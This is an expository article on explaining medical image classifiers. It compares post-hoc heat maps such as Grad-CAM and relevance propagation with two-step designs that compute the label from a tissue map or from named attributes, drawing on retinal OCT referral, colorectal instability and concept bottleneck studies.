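Niehues and colleagues mapped the attention and the score of each tile, and used Grad-CAM to highlight structures inside the top-scoring tiles. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter k in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid Aᵏ, often 14 by 14 cells, with high values where its pattern occurs. To explain the score y for one class, Grad-CAM takes three steps:

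1. For every cell of every grid, it computes the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j), which is how fast the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives one weight αₖ per filter.
3. It adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero: map = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …).

The third step discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that raise the score, and the maps located objects less well without this step. Because the map omits evidence against the class, it may not determine the label. For example, an invented network has two filters, each producing a grid of four cells. Its score is the average of grid 1 minus the average of grid 2, and it outputs "unstable" if the score is above zero. The weights are α₁ = 1/4 and α₂ = −1/4.

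| | Image P | Image Q |
|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Grid 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 |
| Score | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Weighted sum of the grids | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 0 |
| Grad-CAM map | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The maps are identical and the labels are opposite.

Without the clipping, the four cells would add up to the score in both columns. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), relies on this. It requires a network that averages each grid and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. The order of adding doesn't matter, so the score is also the average of the weighted map. Such a network has the intermediary form, with one map per class as h and "choose the class whose map has the highest average" as the second step.

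### Claims that a laboratory could test

To see what the labels were based on, Niehues and colleagues picked tiles with high attention and a high class score. Tiles typical of instability showed poorly formed tumour glands and connective tissue full of immune cells. Tiles typical of stable tumours showed well-formed glands and a lot of connective tissue. Grad-CAM highlighted these structures within the tiles.

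Boge and Mosig (2024) treat such findings as hypotheses about the tissue. If highlighted regions in unstable tumours contain infiltrating immune cells, a targeted stain should reveal them. A laboratory could also cut the regions out with a laser and measure their RNA or proteins. They admit that the hypotheses would first have to be much more precise. For example, nobody has specified how many immune cells a region must contain to count as a hit.

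These experiments remain proposals. Niehues and colleagues tested the labels on the German patients, but they checked the maps only by comparing the highlighted structures with earlier descriptions of such tumours. That comparison relies on the same stained image the network used. The tiles were also favourable cases, because they came from correctly labelled patients with the highest scores. A doctor is more likely to need an explanation for a borderline slide.

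As with any general explanation, the stain could not show whether the label depends on the highlighted tissue. The classifier's AUC would still be 0.92 if the stain revealed no immune cells there.

Boge and Mosig also sketch a way to build the explanation into the classifier. Separate programs would first map the tumour, connective tissue, immune cells and glands, and a classifier would then use these maps. If the classifier received only the maps, it would be intermediary, and a laboratory could check each map behind a doubtful label. Boge and Mosig call the plan speculative and warn that it may not improve accuracy.

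### Ruling out rival explanations

A hypothesis can pass a test that its rivals would also have passed. Boge and Mosig (2025) therefore compare rival hypotheses H and H′ by looking for a new result that is almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true.

The proposed stain for immune cells would fail this standard because it would not distinguish the hypothesis from an obvious alternative. Suppose that under H the classifier responds only to immune cells, and under H′ it responds only to misshapen glands, around which immune cells gather. Under both hypotheses, we would expect immune cells in the highlighted regions. If that result has a probability of 0.9 under each, and the two start out equally likely, they remain equally likely after the stain. Testing a region with misshapen glands but no immune cells would help distinguish them. If a high instability score there has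 a probability of 0.1 under H and 0.9 under H′, observing one lowers the probability of H from 50% to 10%.

Boge and Mosig also ask whether an explanation concerns the disease or, like CompSegNet's tumour map, only the model. For instability, they consider a different classifier, from Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues (2023), *Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*. It produces eight attention maps per slide, and one highlighted mucus-rich tissue, which biologists had already linked causally to instability. This explanation does concern the disease, but Boge and Mosig find that it relies almost entirely on prior knowledge. Researchers used the known mechanism to interpret the map, so the agreement between the two can't count as a test of the mechanism. Only a map that highlighted a factor outside the known mechanism could have led to a new prediction.

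In one map by Niehues and colleagues, the BRAF classifier gave high attention and high scores to muscle outside the tumour that was infiltrated by immune cells. They suggest that the network may have learned poorly, that tissue outside the tumour may carry real information, or that a confounding factor may be at work, but they did not test which explanation is right.

Requiring an explanation to reveal something new makes more sense for a biologist than for a doctor. An explanation of a label can cite familiar features as long as the label depends on them, but a heat map made after training doesn't establish whether it does.

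Both papers obscure this difference by restating the 2022 framework without the condition that the label come from h alone. They describe a classifier that returns h alongside y, and the 2024 paper explicitly allows a post-hoc method to supply h. The 2024 paper still repeats the claim that refuting the hypothesis calls the network into question. That claim is too strong for the classifiers of Niehues and colleagues.

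The 2025 paper makes the opposite mistake and judges CompSegNet's map as if it were post-hoc, which it is not. The paper describes the map as highlighting the pixels most important for the classification, and doubts it because such maps have a poor record. Only post-hoc maps have that record, because they may misrepresent how a network reached its label.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

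Heat maps made after training have had a poor record since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

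Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. Randomisation scrambled the signs of their values, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the gradient was multiplied by the image itself.

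Later work weakened the 2018 finding that guided backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The outcome of the test therefore depends on the images as well as the method. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) nevertheless repeats the 2018 finding.

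The randomisation test can only detect maps that ignore the model's weights. Grad-CAM's map for the invented two-filter network depends on the weights, but it is still the same for images P and Q. Researchers still use the test and sometimes infer too much from it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between the original and randomised maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

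Comparing several methods doesn't show whether a heat map is correct either. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recommend such comparisons but warn that all the methods may agree on the same wrong explanation. There is usually no known correct map to check them against.

### Pixel relevances that add up to the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the post-hoc method that Schuhmacher and colleagues compared with CompSegNet, comes closer to the intermediary form than Grad-CAM. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it. At each layer on the way back from the finished score, the algorithm divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, until every pixel i has a relevance Rᵢ. Ideally nothing gets lost on the way, which *Explaining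 the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* expresses as

f_c(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ,

where f_c(x) is the network's score for class c. Anyone who has a map for every class can add up each one and pick the class with the highest total. Inputs with the same maps must therefore get the same label, and the equation y = g(h) holds.

The network still did not compute its label from the maps, because the algorithm can make them only after the network has computed the score. It is also easy to make a map sum to the score. For an image of four pixels and a score of 2, the maps (2, 0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (5, −3, 0, 0) all do. A program that spread the score evenly over the image would get the right sum for any classifier and explain nothing. The real rules for dividing relevance are more sensible, but there are several, and switching between them changes the map without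 changing any label.

"Derivable from" is a weaker condition than "computed only from". A label is derivable from a map if the map's values determine the label, and an algorithm can ensure this after the label has been computed by encoding the score in the sum of the map's values. A label is computed only from a map if the program makes the map first and then uses nothing else to compute the label. Schuhmacher and colleagues call intermediary explanations stronger because the label can be derived from h, but relevance propagation would also meet that criterion.

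Correcting CompSegNet's map by deleting activation can change the label, whereas a network explained by relevance propagation doesn't use the map to compute its label, so correcting the map has no effect. CAM is like CompSegNet here, because its map requires only the grids and fixed weights, and averaging the map is the network's own calculation in a different order.

In practice, even the total may be lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied relevance propagation to tissue images with a rule that adds a constant, ε = 1, to the size of the denominator when it divides a neuron's relevance, so a neuron with a total input of 4 passes on only 4/5 of its relevance. Rescaling the finished maps to between −1 and 1 also removed the size of the score. Adebayo and colleagues argue that although the values from integrated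 gradients also sum to the output, viewers usually can't see this in the picture, so it hardly affects how they read the map.

### Measuring how well an explanation predicts the output

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, regard a Grad-CAM map as a measurement and not yet an explanation, which they define as a description in ordinary language that lets its reader predict the model's output. They tested one such explanation for a classifier that estimates risk in bowel cancer from stained slides. According to this explanation, aggressive tumour and invasion of fatty tissue raise the score, while well-formed tissue and organised immune infiltration lower it.

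To look for counterexamples, the researchers first moved a small window across a slide in steps, so that it took in more of one feature, and recorded the score at each step. More fat cells among the tumour cells raised the score, as the explanation predicts. But healthy glands also raised it in one place, and immune cells raised it in another, although regions with immune cells often scored low elsewhere. These tests check whether the score depends on a feature, which staining leaves open, but only roughly, because moving the window also removes tissue at the other edge.

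To measure how predictive the explanation was overall, they had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, describe each of 132 patches. GPT-4o then used the description and a given explanation to predict whether the classifier's score was high or low. The table gives the AUC for four explanations.

| Explanation | All 132 patches | 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
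| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The method distinguishes sensible explanations from absurd or inverted ones, but it showed no clear advantage for the detailed explanation over one that mentions only tumour and immune cells. An AUC of 0.62 is also low for an explanation of what the classifier does, although GPT-4o's mistakes in reading tissue may be part of the reason. CompSegNet doesn't need this measurement for the second step, because the 5% rule always predicts the label from the map.

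### What post-hoc maps have in their favour

A post-hoc method leaves the classifier and its accuracy unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, which is post-hoc, with CAM on VGG-16, a standard network for classifying photographs. For CAM, they had to rebuild and retrain the network so that it computed its labels from the maps, and the share of photographs whose top label was wrong rose from 30.4% to 33.4%. With Grad-CAM, it stayed at 30.4%. When they used the maps to draw a box around the object, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of photographs and CAM on 57.2%, so the retrained network's maps were no better at locating objects.

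Existing networks detect microsatellite instability with considerable accuracy. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites an analysis of 30 studies that found a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.86, and European regulators approved a commercial detector in 2022. A classifier restricted to maps of glands, connective tissue and immune cells might miss unstable tumours that these networks detect, because nobody has shown that such maps contain everything the networks use.

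Post-hoc maps can also expose faults in a classifier already in use. If a map highlights a pen mark on the slide, an engineer can cover the mark and run the classifier again. If the label changes, the classifier was relying on the mark, even if the map itself is unreliable. A map that highlights only tumour is much weaker evidence that the classifier is sound. Niehues and colleagues found that pen marks received very little attention and concluded that their model was robust to them, but covering the marks would have been a more direct test.

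## Diagnosing eye disease from a map of retinal tissues

Boge and Mosig's plan to classify tumours from separate maps of their tissues was speculative, but researchers had already built a system of that kind for eye disease. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes this system, which the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissues. A second network receives only the map and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

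The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional image. Each scan has 128 slices through a block of the eye 6 millimetres wide, 6 millimetres long and 2.3 millimetres deep.

### The two networks and their training data

The first network is a three-dimensional version of the U-Net that CompSegNet uses. It assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes. Twelve are parts of the eye, healthy or diseased, such as "subretinal fluid", and three are faults in the image, such as the gap left by a blink. Ophthalmologists drew the training maps by hand for 877 scans, but they outlined about three slices per scan, so the total work was roughly the same as outlining 21 whole scans.

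Training the second network required many more scans but no further drawings. The finished first network converted 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients into maps for the second to train on. The training labels came from a search of the patients' notes and a review of the scans by eye-care professionals. The second network has four outputs for the referral decision (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only) and ten for individual diagnoses. Because the researchers trained the first network separately, on drawings alone, the diagnoses could not influence its maps.

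Parts of many scans are ambiguous, and even an expert can't tell which tissue they show. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the first network with different random starting weights. The five maps agree where the scan is clear and differ where it isn't, and a viewer lets the doctor switch between them. Five copies of the second network then process each map, and the program averages the 25 results:

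y = average of gₖ(hⱼ) over all maps j and all copies k

The interpretable variable is thus a set of five maps. Suppose three of them contain fluid and two do not, and the second network assigns "semi-urgent" a probability of 0.9 for each map with fluid and 0.1 for each map without. The average probability is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58, so the recommendation reflects the uncertainty about the tissue.

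### Error rates beside those of eye specialists

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients and determined the correct referral from each patient's later medical records. The system was wrong about 55 patients (5.5%). Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The best two specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

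The researchers also trained a network to predict the referral directly from the scan, using nearly the same design as the second network and the same 14,884 cases. Its error rate was also 5.5%. This comparison isolates the effect of the map better than the one between CompSegNet and a ResNet-18, but not completely, because the two-step system had the hand-drawn maps as extra training data and averaged 25 results instead of five. These advantages could hide a small loss of accuracy from using the map.

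### Changing the scanner

All the training scans came from one type of Topcon scanner. De Fauw and colleagues then ran the system on scans of 116 patients from a Heidelberg Spectralis, whose images have higher contrast, and the error rate rose to 46.6%. The first network had marked unfamiliar structures as additional layers of the retina, and its five copies produced very different maps.

To adapt the system, ophthalmologists outlined tissues on 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The researchers gave the first network separate input layers for each scanner, then retrained it on these slices and the original 877 scans. They left the second network unchanged, so it was not trained on any diagnosed scans from the new device. The adapted system made four errors in 116 cases. Five specialists, who also had photographs and notes, made between two and four errors each.

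| Scanner | Hand-outlined scans added | Diagnosed scans added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg Spectralis (116 scans) | 152 | 0 | 46.6% | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus (61 scans) | 6 | 0 | 16.4% | 9.8% |

With so few patients, the true error rate on the Spectralis could be from about 1% to 9%, but chance can't explain a fall from 54 errors to four. The Cirrus result is much weaker evidence, since there were six errors instead of ten.

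The researchers could keep the second network, g, because the label depends on the scan only through the map. If the two scanners produce scans x₁ and x₂ of the same eye, and the first network turns both into the same map h, both scans get the same label, g(h). What g has learned about how diseases alter the tissues still applies. If g also received the scan, so that y = g(h, x), then g(h, x₁) and g(h, x₂) could differ even if the map were perfect, and the researchers would have needed diagnosed scans from the new scanner to retrain g.

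The maps must also look alike across scanners. De Fauw and colleagues call their map device-independent, but their experiment shows only that the referrals stayed accurate. The maps may still contain traces of the scanner. Such traces are strong in the internal features of foundation models, large networks trained on huge image collections and then adapted to many tasks. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), a linear classifier used the features of four such models to identify which of two scanners had produced an image, with at least 99.9% accuracy. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that the features tend to group slides by scanner instead of by specimen. A classifier that uses these features may still ignore the scanner, but nobody can check this by looking at the features.

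### A readable map with an unreadable rule

CompSegNet's second step, the 5% rule, fits in one sentence. De Fauw and colleagues' second step is a deep network that processes a map of about 4.5 million points, and nobody can state which maps it labels "urgent".

A variable is readable if people can tell what its values mean and check them against the sample. The rule that computes the label from the variable is readable if people can apply it without running the program. The retinal system has a readable variable but an unreadable rule. A classifier that computes the label as a short weighted sum of a foundation model's internal features has the opposite combination.

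Without a readable rule, the argument that derives a label's meaning from two premises fails, because it needs a statement of how the map determines the label. If a map shows new blood vessels and fluid and the label is "urgent", a doctor may assume that the vessels were the reason. That would be medically sound, since Moorfields defines an urgent case by abnormal vessels growing from the layer beneath the retina, but the network may have relied on the fluid or on the thickness of a healthy layer.

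The readable map still lets a doctor disregard a referral when the map is visibly wrong. She can also delete the fluid from the map and rerun the second network to see whether its referral changes. But the edited map may not resemble one from any real eye, and then the result is weak evidence of how the network handles real patients' maps.

The system uses a readable rule for two conditions, drusen (deposits under the retina) and epiretinal membranes (thin layers of tissue on its surface). It detects each by comparing its volume on the map with a threshold. The AUCs were 0.974 for drusen and 0.966 for epiretinal membranes, compared with 0.980 to 1.000 for the conditions that the second network diagnosed. The lower AUCs may be due to the conditions rather than the rule, because small deposits and thin membranes are hard to outline.

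De Fauw and colleagues warn that a map with one label per point may lack information that other diagnoses require. They suggest adding channels for continuous properties such as inflammation. Each new channel would need its own testable meaning.

### Maps drawn by hand and maps inferred from labels

The ophthalmologists' drawings set the intended meaning of each class on the map before training began. The explanatory hypothesis is that points labelled "subretinal fluid" are subretinal fluid, and training directly optimizes the network to make this true. CompSegNet learned its map from image labels alone, so its developers had to find out afterwards what the active pixels marked.

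The tissue map can still be wrong. When the first network processed Spectralis scans before retraining, many of its labels were wrong, even though the intended meanings of its classes had not changed. An independent test of the map would need another measurement of the eye, such as photographs taken after injecting a dye that leaks from abnormal vessels. Comparing the map with new drawings is not an independent test, just as it was not for CompSegNet on stained images.

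Drawings also take a long time to make. *Learning to segment images with classification labels* (2019) describes a pathologist who spent about 20% of the time identifying cancer and 80% drawing its boundaries. The datasets it surveyed had an average of 49,000 images if they came with image labels and 358 if they came with outlines. In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* (2023), Hooper, Chen and colleagues argue that newer methods have made outlines much less work to use. In their experiments, classifying through segmentation (outlining structures in an image) needed up to ten times fewer labelled images and improved a measure of robustness to misleading correlations by up to 44.8%.

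Some products only produce the map and leave the decision to the doctor. The Vienna Fluid Monitor, which is approved in Europe as a medical device, marks fluid in OCT scans and was trained on experts' pixel-by-pixel annotations, according to *Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration*.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems segment the image before diagnosing it but don't compute the diagnosis from the segmentation alone. *HierarchiRetina* (Uddin, Farhan and colleagues, 2026) grades diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, from colour photographs. The program maps the blood vessels and four kinds of lesion, then passes the maps and the photograph to a grading network. To see whether the maps mattered, the researchers measured the agreement between predicted and correct grades on 3,714 images, on a scale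 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Maps given to the grading network | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct image | 0.7726 |
| Blank | 0.7725 |
| Another image | 0.7724 |

The network had learned to ignore the maps. Uddin and colleagues then retrained it with a stronger initial connection to them, but it still ignored them, perhaps because the photograph already shows the lesions. They conclude that the maps "support review but do not explain the grade". Withholding the photograph would force the network to use the maps, but would probably make the grades worse, because the maps were inaccurate for microaneurysms, the only lesions in mild disease (Dice score 0.184).

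*SAIL* (2026) uses segmentation even more loosely. Its network first learns to outline the layers of the retina but then computes the diagnosis from internal features. A post-hoc method supplies the explanation.

Other systems do classify from measurements or structures extracted from a map. *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) converts segmented retinal vessels into a graph and classifies it with a neural network, so the variable is readable but the rule is not. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, made the rule readable as well. Their program maps the vessels in a photograph, divides the retina into rings around the optic disc and measures properties such as vessel width and colour in each ring. Logistic regression then gives every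 diagnosis c a score:

score(c) = b(c) + w₁(c)h₁ + w₂(c)h₂ + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the measurements. Anyone can calculate how much each one contributed to the choice between two diagnoses. The interpretable variable is the list of measurements, not the vessel map, because the colours come from the photograph.

Li and colleagues compared this classifier with RETFound, a foundation model trained on about 1.6 million retinal images. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

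| Dataset | Measurements, automatic vessel maps | Measurements, expert vessel maps | RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRF (45 images) | 91.1 | 100 | 91.1 |
| FIVES (381 images) | 72.4 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| SUSTech-SYSU (1,016 images) | 89.6 | – | 94.6 |

On the two larger datasets, the readable classifier with automatic maps was five to eight percentage points less accurate. RETFound isn't always the best direct classifier. On SUSTech-SYSU, a general image network reached 96.4%. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that a general network less than a tenth of RETFound's size detected diabetic macular oedema with 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for RETFound.

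Some of a direct classifier's accuracy may come from differences in how the photographs were taken. RETFound scored 92.7% on FIVES, where the visible circle of retina was slightly larger in photographs of healthy eyes. Its accuracy fell to 80.6% after Li and colleagues cropped all the photographs to the same region. They also trained both classifiers on FIVES and tested them on HRF. The one based on measurements got 77.8% right, while RETFound got 33.3%, the same as if it had given every eye the same one of the three diagnoses. This comparison favoured the classifier based on measurements, because its measurements came from expert vessel maps and the researchers had not fine-tuned RETFound.

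A measurement may also not capture what its readable name suggests. One group of measurements is meant to reflect blood oxygen, and removing this group lowered accuracy on HRF from 91.1% to 77.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these values are not calibrated measurements of oxygen and that the camera and the pigmentation of the eye can affect them. The classifier therefore relies heavily on values that have not been confirmed to reflect blood oxygen.

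Errors in the vessel map add to the problem. *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that small local errors can grow when a program converts the map into measurements. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' classifier on HRF ranged from 80.0% to 91.1% depending only on the segmentation program. SA-UNetv2, which gave the lowest accuracy, was one of the two leaders in Yan and colleagues' benchmark, so a good overall match with expert maps does not guarantee good diagnoses. With only 45 images, though, the difference is five patients.

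For some diseases, existing networks can't draw an adequate map. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The classifiers recognised most cases in which the patient already had a chest tube, which treats the condition, but failed on those without one. A classifier that received only an outline of the collapsed area could not use the tube as a cue, but the best segmentation network at drawing that outline reached a Dice score of only 0.478.

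## Bird species and knee X-rays classified from named attributes

The interpretable variable can be a list of named attributes, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", instead of a map. In 2009 Lampert and colleagues identified animals from attributes, and Kumar and colleagues recognised faces from them. A program that has learned to detect stripes on some species can use them to recognise another striped species for which it has few training images. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate, and researchers then used attributes mainly for tasks with few training examples.

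In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea for ordinary classification. They call the attributes concepts, and they call a network that computes its label only from predicted concepts a concept bottleneck model. Such a network has the intermediary form, with the list of attribute scores as h.

### The photographs and the X-rays

The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one non-expert crowd worker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had. These answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked "black wings" in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got that label, even if the wings were out of view. The researchers then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

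The other dataset has 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients, and the task is to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. The attributes are ten X-ray findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists use these findings to decide the grade, so the findings come close to defining the label.

Radiologists had assessed eight of the ten findings only in patients who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. Because those zeros follow from the grades, the findings look somewhat more informative about the grade than they are.

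### Three ways to train the two steps

Let c be the annotated attributes of a training image and y* its correct label. The loss L_C measures how far the predicted attributes are from c, summed over all attributes, and L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from y*. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the first step f and the second step g, with losses summed over the training images.

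1. Independent training fits the steps separately. The first step minimises Σ L_C(f(x), c), and the second minimises Σ L_Y(g(c), y*). The second step learns from the annotated attributes, although in use it receives predicted ones.
2. Sequential training fits f in the same way and then keeps it fixed while g minimises Σ L_Y(g(f(x)), y*). The second step can therefore adapt to the mistakes of the first.
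3. Joint training fits both steps at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(g(f(x)), y*) + λ L_C(f(x), c)].

In joint training, λ sets the weight on predicting the attributes correctly. With λ = 0 the result is an ordinary network, whose h need not match the named attributes, and a very large λ approximates sequential training. At values in between, training to predict the label can distort the attribute scores. For example, if a "black wings" score identifies species better when it also responds to another feature, joint training will push it to respond to that feature too. The researchers used λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

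Both classifiers used a deep network for the first step. For the birds, the second step computed a weighted sum of the attribute scores for each species and chose the species with the highest sum. A person can check each sum by hand, although there are 200 sums with 112 weights each. For the knees, the second step was a small three-layer network, which is harder to follow.

### Errors beside an ordinary network

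The table gives the errors on new images. The error in the knee grade is the root-mean-square error on the scale from 0 to 3, and the error in the findings is in standard deviations.

| Network | Knee grade | Knee findings | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
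| Ordinary | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary, also trained to output attributes | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

An ordinary network does not output attributes, so Koh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict them from its inner layers. The classifier's errors were higher than those of models trained on the attributes, which suggests that a network does not reliably learn the attributes people name unless it is trained to.

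Computing the grade from the findings did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, where independent training produced over a third more errors than the ordinary network, although Koh and colleagues call the results comparable.

The network in the last row is the fairest baseline for measuring how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. It learned the same attributes but computed the species separately, so its attributes support only a general explanation. Its species error rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than the joint bottleneck's. Some of the benefit of attribute annotations therefore comes from training on them, which doesn't require a bottleneck.

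Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used attributes written by a language model and found larger accuracy gaps between the bottleneck and an unrestricted classifier on tasks with more varied images. On images of 100 kinds of object, the unrestricted classifier was correct for 91.3% and the bottleneck for 82.3%. On 365 kinds of scene, the figures were 47.3% and 33.6%. Training the bottleneck's second step to imitate the unrestricted classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5% on objects and 35.4% on scenes.

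The gap also depends on the network that processes the image. With the strongest network Tapli and colleagues tried, the unrestricted classifier reached 96.6% on the objects and the best bottleneck reached 96.1%. They caution that such bottlenecks may still carry label information that the attribute names don't convey, so a small gap doesn't prove that the named attributes are sufficient.

### How much accuracy the attributes allow

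A bottleneck can be less accurate because the attributes leave out something the image contains. Since h is a function of x, knowing both says no more about the correct label than knowing x alone. Splitting that information into the part in h and the rest gives

MI(y*; x) = MI(y*; h) + MI(y*; x | h).

The last term is the information the image adds about the correct label once h is known. It can't be negative, so MI(y*; h) ≤ MI(y*; x), which is the data processing inequality. The variable h is complete, meaning it loses no information about the correct label, exactly when the last term is zero.

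Barbiero and colleagues' condition has the same form as completeness but concerns the label the classifier outputs. Completeness concerns the correct label, so it depends on the attributes and the birds, and no architecture can guarantee it.

The limit on accuracy follows from what the best possible second step would do. For each value v of h, it would choose the species s that is most common among birds with that value:

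highest possible accuracy = sum over v of the largest P(h = v and y* = s).

Suppose there are four equally likely species and the only attribute is "striped breast", which two of them have. The second step can predict only one species for striped birds and one for plain birds, so it is right at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 50% of the time. Adding a second attribute, "curved beak", which one striped and one plain species have, gives each species its own combination and raises the limit to 100%. If the two striped species were instead the ones with curved beaks, the second attribute would add no information.

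A classifier that uses only k yes/no attributes can distinguish at most 2ᵏ classes. With seven attributes it can distinguish at most 128 species, which limits its accuracy on 200 equally common species to 64%. Distinguishing all 200 requires at least eight attributes.

The 112 bird attributes are complete by construction, because after the majority vote each species has its own list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that an independently trained bottleneck with only 22 of the attributes identified 47.6% of birds. A network that also passed 500 unnamed numbers to the second step identified 73.3%, so the photographs contained much information that the 22 attributes did not. Accuracy is limited by all the information in h, including any that the attribute names don't describe. For example, a score such as 0.83 can carry more information than a yes or no.

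### How errors in the attributes accumulate

Even a complete set of attributes is of little use if the first step often gets them wrong. If ten attributes are each correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are correct with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so a rule that needs all ten would fail on about two images in three.

Redundant attributes reduce the damage. With the two attributes in the example of four species, both are correct with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and any mistake leads to the wrong species. Suppose instead that there are five attributes, and the species have the lists 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011. Any two lists differ in at least three places, so a list with one mistake is still closest to the right species. The second step is then correct with probability at least

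0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.92.

The three additional attributes would be superfluous if the first step never made mistakes. They help because it does.

Koh and colleagues' networks got 3.4% of the 112 attributes wrong, an average of almost four per photograph. If these errors were independent, all 112 attributes would be correct for only 2% of photographs, yet the networks named the right species for 76%. One possible explanation is that the attributes are redundant, so the species can be identified even when some are wrong. Another is that the errors are not independent, because the network identifies the species first and then outputs the attributes that species usually has. It would then get all 112 right whenever it identified the species correctly.

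### When the bottleneck helps

Attributes can help when there are few training images. On the knee X-rays, a sequentially trained model using about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. However, each X-ray needs eleven annotations (ten findings and a grade) instead of one, so the smaller set still requires about 2.75 times as many annotations. This is worthwhile if it is harder to find patients than radiologists to annotate their X-rays.

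There was no such advantage on the birds. The ordinary network and the joint bottleneck were more accurate than the other two models at every amount of data, and the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when there was little data.

Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case that suggests why the datasets differ. The input consists of d numbers, the k attributes are weighted sums of these numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the attributes plus noise with variance σ_Y². Excess error is the error above that of the best possible predictor. As the amount of training data grows,

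excess error with independent training / excess error of the ordinary model ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

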